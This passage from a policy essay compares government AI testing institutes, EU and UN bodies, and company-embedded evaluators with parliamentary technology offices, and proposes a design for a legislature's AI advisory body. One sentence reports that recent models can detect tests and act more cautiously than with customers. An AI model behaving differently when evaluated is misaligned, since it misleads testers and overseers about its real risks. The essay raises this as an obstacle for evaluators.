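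The institute's remit is equally easy to change. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle did not need a vote in Parliament, because no Act set out the institute's purpose.

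There was a reasonable case for the change, since a hundred specialists cannot study everything and Britain has other regulators that deal with discrimination. But an opposition member might want to know whether a chatbot treats benefit claimants differently according to their names, and the public body with the best testers had just been told to concentrate on something else. Under the Bundestag's consensus rule, a German minister could not have taken a subject off TAB's list in this way.

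### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute, also founded in 2023, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", and that NASA was hurrying to comply in October. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

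It has also lost two directors in a year. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Collin Burns held the post for four days in April and Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in since.

The centre also lost some of its work. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, the head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they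 carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

The centre still publishes some work, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's own list includes later items on Chinese models and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. But the models named on the list since June are all Chinese, so an American legislator will not learn there what the government has found out about American models, which most of the voters use.

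Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that officials could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The sources are anonymous and the arrangement is informal, so it is hard to tell how much has changed in practice. The lack of money is clearer, since the centre gets about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute.

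### What Congress could find out

Members of Congress may know little about decisions based on tests of a model. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

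The senators did not dispute that the danger might have been real. They asked which officials judge a model's risk, what standards they use, and what role the centre plays. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that the centre's role was limited. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

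Members of both parties have objected to the secrecy. Budd, a Republican, asked that the centre be allowed to publish again "to the extent possible". Khanna asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also asked why it had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, when it was supposed to study them under the administration's own AI plan.

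The recipient of a letter doesn't have to reply, though. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), the Commerce Department had not formally answered any request from the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department, not just AI. As a member of the minority party, she has few ways to compel an answer.

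*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard test of accountability, under which a competent body must be able to see what an agency does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. Congress has had trouble with the first two. It could impose consequences by cutting the centre's budget, but that would punish the testers for the silence of the officials above them.

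In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

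A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its job. But the centre would remain in an executive department, so a statute alone would not make Congress its client. Obernolte also sponsors the bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, which suggests he sees the two needs as separate.

### The EU's AI Office and its experts

The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 as part of its administration. Unlike the British and American institutes, the office has legal power over the companies. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence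 yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone and must declare their interests publicly. They can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then informs a board of national representatives and may open an investigation.

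The European Parliament has no role in this procedure. It helped write the Act, and the Commission must send it an evaluation of the AI Office by August 2028. The evaluation will be useful for judging whether the office has enough power, but it will come too late for a member who wants to know about a model that companies are releasing this winter. The member would have to question the Commission or ask STOA for a study, and STOA's contractors have no right to inspect a model.

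The EU's bodies are therefore better protected than the British institute against a change of minister, and they depend less on the companies' goodwill. But they are still part of the executive, and their job is narrower than technology assessment. An enforcement office mainly checks whether a company has met its legal duties. It has no particular reason to examine whether those duties are the right ones, which a legislature would need to know before changing the law.

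### Two panels that review the evidence

Two other groups do not test models. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. They describe the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the safeguards work, but make no policy recommendations.

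This is the closest of the new bodies to a parliamentary office in style. Anyone can read the report, so a member of a small parliament with no office of its own gets the same text as a minister in a large country. But nobody in that parliament can ask the writers to look into a particular question, and the report doesn't cover how its findings fit with national law. Like TAB, it has a problem with old evidence because it depends on published research. The writers have tried to reduce the delay by issuing shorter updates between editions. Their secretariat is at the British institute, which gives them experienced support but also makes the project depend on one government's continued funding.

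The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They may not deal with military uses of AI. They present their work to a global meeting of governments. The UN scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

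The panel draws its members from all regions, which should help it avoid the climate panel's early trouble establishing legitimacy with developing countries. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against the list of members in February 2026, so American legislators may find the panel easy to ignore even if its science is good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

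In autumn 2026, two companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

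OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators could see more than a government tester who receives only a finished model. They may learn how staff trained it, which warnings they discussed and whether they followed their own safety rules. As with integrated assessment, the evaluators may also start work while developers can still make changes.

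Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host evaluators, who therefore work there with the company's permission, as do the assessors who visit laboratories. METR works in both companies, so it can compare them, but it would also lose a good deal if it fell out with either.

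The limits on publication could matter more to lawmakers than to researchers. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company failed to monitor some of its AI agents. If a redaction hides which agents these were, other researchers could still learn from the mistake, but a committee would not know whether the agents had been working for a hospital or a power company. Even a short delay could mean that a report comes out after the vote it was needed for.

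### How they compare with parliamentary offices

The government institutes are much faster than TAB. The British and American institutes published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the same month the Chinese company Moonshot released the model. The assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to Khanna. TAB took about two years over its report on biological weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institutes asked one narrow question while TAB examined the law, the science and the policy options together. But TAB has no testers, so it could not have answered the narrow question.

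Even testers with full access to a model can misjudge it. Rost points out that recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. If a model acts more cautiously in a test than with customers, it may seem safer than it is. Parliamentary offices that rely on the institutes' results would repeat this error without being able to spot it.

Parliamentary offices cover a wider range of questions than the institutes, which mostly study what their governments consider a security risk. A test can show whether a model writes working malware, but it can't settle whether employers should be allowed to let the model rank their staff, who should pay when it makes a mistake, or whether schools should use it. TAB and its counterparts already study such subjects.

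The institutes also lack anything like OTA's board or the Bundestag's consensus rule. The unanimous vote on Obernolte's bill shows that Republicans and Democrats can agree that the American centre should exist, but they have had no joint say in what it tests or publishes. As a result, a new government may see an institute as its predecessor's project, and the opposition may distrust findings that suit the minister. The British and American institutes both lost "safety" from their names within about two years of their founding.

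### How the findings reach lawmakers

Public reports have been the most useful channel so far. TAB could use the British institute's study of novices in its report on biological weapons, without a special procedure between London and Berlin, because the institute had published the result. But if an administration told its testers to stop publishing, TAB would again have to rely on the companies' own figures.

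Parliament also hears about the institute's work from ministers. Narayan told the House of Commons that the institute was testing new models, but not what it had found. He also said the government might add to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance on how organisations report near misses with AI. The House of Lords was considering the bill at the time, so its members may have to vote on such rules while the evidence for them is held by a government department. A committee can invite the institute's staff to testify, but British civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and may not be free to contradict them.

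Germany's federal government is expanding its ability to analyse and evaluate advanced AI models independently, and wants common safety standards, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), a parliamentary news item of 27 October. "Independently" presumably means without relying on the companies, though the work would not be independent of the government.

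German testers could, within weeks, give TAB's researchers information about a new model that they cannot find in the literature. But if the testers work for a ministry, the governing parties will get their results more easily than the opposition will. Opposition parties asked for a German OTA in the 1970s because of the same gap in information. Any parliamentary group can put written questions to the government about the tests, but the government can withhold details that it considers a danger to national security, and with frontier AI those may be most of the details that matter.

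## How should a legislature design a standing advisory body on advanced AI?

The best choice is probably a general technology office with a permanent AI team. It should have a legal right to see test results on new models, and the opposition should help set its agenda. No legislature has run such a body, so most of the evidence comes from offices that studied other technologies.

A lesson from those offices applies to AI if its cause is still present. OTA closed because few members used it and a new majority wanted to cut Congress's own costs. An AI office could close for the same reasons, since neither was related to the technologies OTA studied. But TAB could assess climate-friendly shipping from public research, whereas companies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI. What parliaments have learned about parties, budgets and elections mostly still applies, but an AI office needs to gather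 evidence, set deadlines and hire differently.

### A general office or one for AI alone

The oldest surviving parliamentary technology assessment offices all cover technology in general. Some politicians now want more specialised bodies. Dario Tamburrano's *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), for example, asks the European Parliament for a standing committee on AI and robotics, partly because of weapons that choose their own targets.

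Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, sorts possible AI institutions by whether they coordinate other bodies, analyse information, develop policy or investigate compliance. A parliamentary advisory body would mainly analyse information. Stix expects a body that analyses one subject to become expert in it quickly, while one that covers many may need outside help, which takes time. Such delays matter more with AI than with shipping, because developers may replace their models while a generalist spends four months learning the field.

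The argument for a general office is that members rarely vote on AI by itself. Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by June, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, and AI now comes up in almost every policy debate. The best answer to an AI problem may also lie outside AI. TAB's most practical option against AI-assisted biological weapons was to screen orders for synthetic DNA. An office staffed only by AI specialists would have been more likely to look for controls on the model.

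An AI-only body would also depend on legislators staying interested in one subject. A legislator who cares mostly about energy or farming would have little reason to defend its budget, and OTA suffered from having too few defenders. The AI body's staff would also have a professional interest in making AI seem important.

The general office is probably a better choice than a new AI body, as long as its managers cannot move the AI team to other work whenever a report runs late. If a parliament's existing office is too slow or too unpopular to change, a new body may be better, because building an institution can be quicker and cheaper than reforming one, as Stix points out.

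### Law, contract or yearly budget

OTA's founding law did not protect its funding, while TAB has lasted 36 years on a contract, a rule of procedure and a budget line. U.S. Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology Access* describes a bill that would strengthen OTA's "existing authorization", so the law is evidently still in force even though the office has had no staff for three decades.

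If an AI advisory body is to see companies' confidential test results, the legislature has to give it that right by law. TAB needs no special powers to read published research, but a contract between a parliament and a research institute cannot oblige an AI company to show either of them anything. This is one of the firmer conclusions here.

The body's funding should cover several years. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that project funding can produce good individual evaluations but not the lasting staff and knowledge needed to follow models from one update to the next. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to judge AI companies' answers about control and accountability, and recommends that two years of funding be committed before that body publishes its first judgement.

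That body would get its money from a levy on AI companies and investors, paid into an arm's-length account. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) prefers charitable foundations for an international body that would watch for signs that humans are losing control of AI, but acknowledges that foundations can change their priorities faster than elections change governments. A parliamentary office should probably avoid both sources of funding. If companies funded it, even through a levy, any finding that suited them would look suspicious.

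Transformer puts OTA's final budget at $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. His figure is a rough guess by one supporter, but it suggests that the $6 million in recent funding requests would cover only a small fraction of the cost.

### Inside parliament or outside

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls for a clear buffer between experts and politicians in its proposal for an international Commission on Frontier AI, which would try to establish what scientists agree on. OTA's early years support the case for a buffer, since board members then had their own aides inside the office. The Bundestag created one by hiring an outside institute.

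A suitable institute would be harder to find for AI. An institute that knows frontier models well may depend on the companies that build them for grants or access. Several of Ho's co-authors had similar ties, having worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A parliament can also control secret documents more easily if its own staff read them in the parliament building.

Distance also has a drawback. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists thinks a new OTA needs people who find out what evidence lawmakers could use, and when, and who take lawmakers' questions back to researchers. This is easier for people who work near the lawmakers. Fitsilis argues in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2019) that parliamentary research services and specialised agencies could provide in-depth analysis and strategic advice on algorithms. He has a stake in the argument because he works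 for the Greek parliament's research service, but such services do already know the members.

A small core staff inside parliament that contracts out longer research seems the best arrangement. This is a weak conclusion, because both in-house offices and offices run by outside organizations have lasted. A parliament whose parties fight over every appointment would do better to have an outside organization run the office.

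### Who sets the agenda

OTA served mainly committee chairs, which left out most members, while the Bundestag's consensus rule lets each party block a topic.

Slow topic rounds are a bigger drawback when the subject is AI. If the largest companies keep releasing models about every seven weeks, around eleven will appear between one TAB topic round and the next, 18 months later. Stix also warns that whoever frames the question can unintentionally narrow the answer.

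The office should therefore accept requests in more than one way. Any member could ask for quick help. The parties could choose the large studies by consensus, because these are expensive and need support from all sides. The opposition could start a fixed number of smaller studies without the majority's permission, and the staff could choose some topics themselves. A 2023 version of the American revival bill, introduced in the House of Representatives, would also have set up a yearly meeting at which members could suggest topics to the board.

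The majority should not control the advisory body's agenda alone. The evidence for this is strong, because the opposition usually has less information. Any initial split of studies between the two sides would be a guess, which the parliament could adjust after a few years.

### Report formats and deadlines

OTA's critics complained that its reports arrived after legislators had voted. A report on AI could be out of date even if it arrived before the vote. Ho and colleagues observe that the frontier models of a year earlier are already outdated and widely available. They suspect that AI may be changing fast enough to require less formal advisory panels, which could react faster than the commission they propose.

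A parliament with a standing office can still use such panels. The permanent staff would keep a list of experts who have already declared their interests and could start work within days. The office should offer quick answers, medium-length studies and long reports, and narrow the question when it has less time. With every finding, it should name the AI model tested, give the date of the test, and say what new result would make it reconsider the finding.

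Long reports are still worth writing on questions that outlast any one model, such as who should pay when an AI system causes an accident. Both TAB and OTA's would-be successors have moved towards shorter formats, so the need for several formats is well established.

### Recruiting against industry pay

Unlike POST and TAB, an advisory body on advanced AI would have to compete with the world's richest companies for staff. Transformer reports that AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. The British government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits.

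The office needs few people at that price. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute does not expect such offices to attract people at the cutting edge, but thinks they can find staff who know far more than the average legislator. Most of the work is explaining evidence and comparing policies, but a few staff have to be able to test a model, or at least recognise a bad test. Stix similarly argues that outside experts are of limited use if nobody in the office knows what to ask them.

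At an illustrative $500,000 a year each, ten testers would take $5 million of a $6 million budget. A small office could afford two or three and pay other specialists by the day. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends that public testing institutes have dedicated programmes to recruit and pay leading professionals.

People on leave from AI companies would be cheaper, but the office should keep them off any study that affects their employer. Exempting a few posts from the usual pay limits is easy to justify, though it may annoy colleagues who earn less than half as much.

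### More committee staff instead?

A legislature could hire experts for its committees instead of creating a new office. Unlike a written report, a committee aide is in the room when members rewrite a clause, knows what they want and can answer questions within the hour. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress both to hire more staff and to rebuild its technical office.

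The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) illustrates why this matters with a draft bill that AI lobbyists were circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A knowledgeable aide might ask how anyone would prove before release that such harm was imminent.

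Fellowships are a cheaper version of the same idea. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff. Critics told Transformer that such programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

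The main weakness is that an aide works for one side. The other party has little reason to trust the aide's analysis, and the aide may leave when the member loses an election. If forty committees each had their own expert, the experts would also duplicate some of each other's work.

Aides and an office are more useful together, because aides who understand AI ask the office better questions. If money is very short, hiring committee staff for both parties is probably the better first step, since it brings help sooner and may create the demand that OTA lacked.

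### Public evidence or confidential access

An office that uses only public evidence can show every reader how it reached its findings. Members can quote the findings in debate, and the losing side can have them checked. The office also doesn't rely on AI companies for early access, which might make it hesitate to publish something they disliked.

With frontier AI, however, the public evidence is often the company's own account. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that outside tests often produce much lower scores than developers report. It also describes how OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned of this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. A lower outside score may mean that the company exaggerated or that the testers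 drew out less of the model's ability, and an office without access to the details could not tell which.

Stix points out that an analyser who relies on confidential access has to trust the provider to hand over complete and accurate information. The office therefore needs some ability to run its own checks, at least on models already on sale.

A workable compromise is to let the office read test results from companies and government institutes in confidence, but publish its own conclusions. When it relies on secret information, it should say so and name who insisted on secrecy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supports giving policymakers access to evidence from the people closest to the technology.

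Parliament should also be told when a company refuses to give testers access to a model. Rost points out that in Britain nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to provide a model before release. A duty to report refusals would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets, so it is the safest recommendation here. There are good arguments for a right to read confidential results, but it has no parliamentary track record.

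The office does not need to test unreleased models itself, because government institutes already do this and private organisations may do more of it. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations. Applying is voluntary, and applicants need "expertise, independence, and documented methods", according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A second California law creates a register of AI auditors, who must sign up by 2029. Virginia has asked its Technology and Science Commission to study whether verification organisations would be useful there, which is the kind of question a parliamentary office could answer.

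### Public participation

Outside Denmark, there is little evidence that citizens' panels change policy. Many panel members already use AI at work or at home, unlike gene technology in 1987, so they can describe its effects from experience. But preparing a panel takes too long for questions about a newly released model.

Software might make participation cheaper. In a study of *AI-Voyager* (2026), volunteers read an AI bill for three minutes, explored it with an AI assistant for nine, and then answered questions with the assistant hidden. The study shows how people used the system but doesn't show whether their answers would help a parliament. Relying on an AI company's model to explain a law about AI companies also creates a conflict of interest.

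The office should probably use panels for long studies that depend on value judgments, but only if a committee promises to reply.

### Protection from a hostile majority

No parliament can stop a later one from closing the office. OTA, the Flemish institute and the Danish Board of Technology all lost their support through ordinary political decisions. An office that advises on AI could also come under pressure from well-funded companies, although they might welcome it. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. Much of this lobbying had nothing to do with AI.

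A majority may find it easier to narrow the office's work than to close it. The British government changed its AI institute's purpose without a vote. A founding law should therefore state the office's purpose and require votes from both sides to dismiss the director. *Who Can Say No?* proposes testing independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them.

Publishing reports by default also helps, because a new majority cannot easily withdraw a report that thousands of people have downloaded. Rost makes a similar point about the British institute's testing software, which is freely available and would remain so if the institute closed.

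Such rules can make an attack slower and more visible, but long-term mandates have a poor record. Stix notes that most attempts to create government commissioners for future generations failed after a short time. Having regular users in every party would probably protect the body better than any rule.

### Evaluation and renewal

The Bundestag must renew TAB's contract every five years, but nobody regularly surveys members on whether they use its reports. The 2023 US bill would have required a yearly report to the subcommittees that control the budget. That report would have listed requests received and studies started, which show how busy an office is but not whether it helps.

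One advantage of assessing AI is that predictions can often be checked within a year or two, such as a prediction that a new model will not help novices build a weapon, or that the next one will pass a certain test. The office should record such judgements with probabilities and publish how they turned out. *Who Can Say No?* similarly proposes a body that would publish its mistakes every year.

Every five years, outside reviewers should examine this record and interview members of parliament, including those who never use the office. The office should continue unless parliament votes to end it. If its mandate expired automatically, a majority could close it by not renewing it.

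### One model release, three deadlines

Suppose a committee is considering a bill that requires outside testing before a power company connects an AI agent to its control systems. The bill covers only models that score above 60 per cent on a named hacking test. Eight weeks before the vote, a company releases a model that it says is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems, and a member asks whether the new model makes the threshold useless. The example and its figures are illustrative.

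| Answer due | Who works on it | Evidence, with its age on delivery | What the committee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | An analyst, a tester and a lawyer | The company's tests, four weeks; the office's quick test, one day; published trials of older models, a year or more | Two pages on what is known and which clauses it affects |
| Six weeks | Four staff and six outside experts who disagree with each other | A larger test, two weeks; a government institute's confidential results, ten weeks; interviews with power companies, up to four weeks | Fifteen pages with policy options |
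| One year | Six staff, a contractor and a citizens' panel | Incident reports, up to a year; a trial with control-room engineers, five to eight months | A full report with options for amending the law |

By Wednesday, the tester has given the model 50 new tasks of the kind used in the named test. The model completes 31 (62 per cent), whereas its predecessor completed 20 of 50 similar tasks (40 per cent). The improvement is probably real, but with so few tasks it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 41 percentage points. The company reports a score of 75 per cent. The lawyer notices that the bill does not specify who must run the test. This may be the most useful point in the two-day answer, because a company wanting to avoid the rule could run the test itself and make little effort to get a high score.

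For the six-week answer, the office gives each model 400 tasks. If the percentages stay the same, the likely range for the improvement narrows to 15 to 29 points. The new model's own score could still be anywhere from roughly 57 to 67 per cent, so it may fall on either side of the threshold. This suggests that a fixed score is a poor legal test. The office can offer alternatives, such as letting a regulator decide on wider evidence, or covering every AI agent that a power company connects to its control systems. The second option is simpler, but it would also burden companies that use harmless agents. The experts disagree about the costs, and the office reports their disagreement. The committee gets the answer two weeks before the vote, and by then another company may have released a better model.

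After a year, about seven newer models have appeared, so a report on the original model would be mainly of historical interest. The office instead studies what power companies did with AI agents, what went wrong and who paid for the damage. The citizens' panel considers how much risk of a power cut people would accept for cheaper electricity. By now parliament has probably voted on the bill, and the report could easily go unread. The committee can prevent this by adding to the bill, at the start, a requirement to review the law a few months after the report is due.
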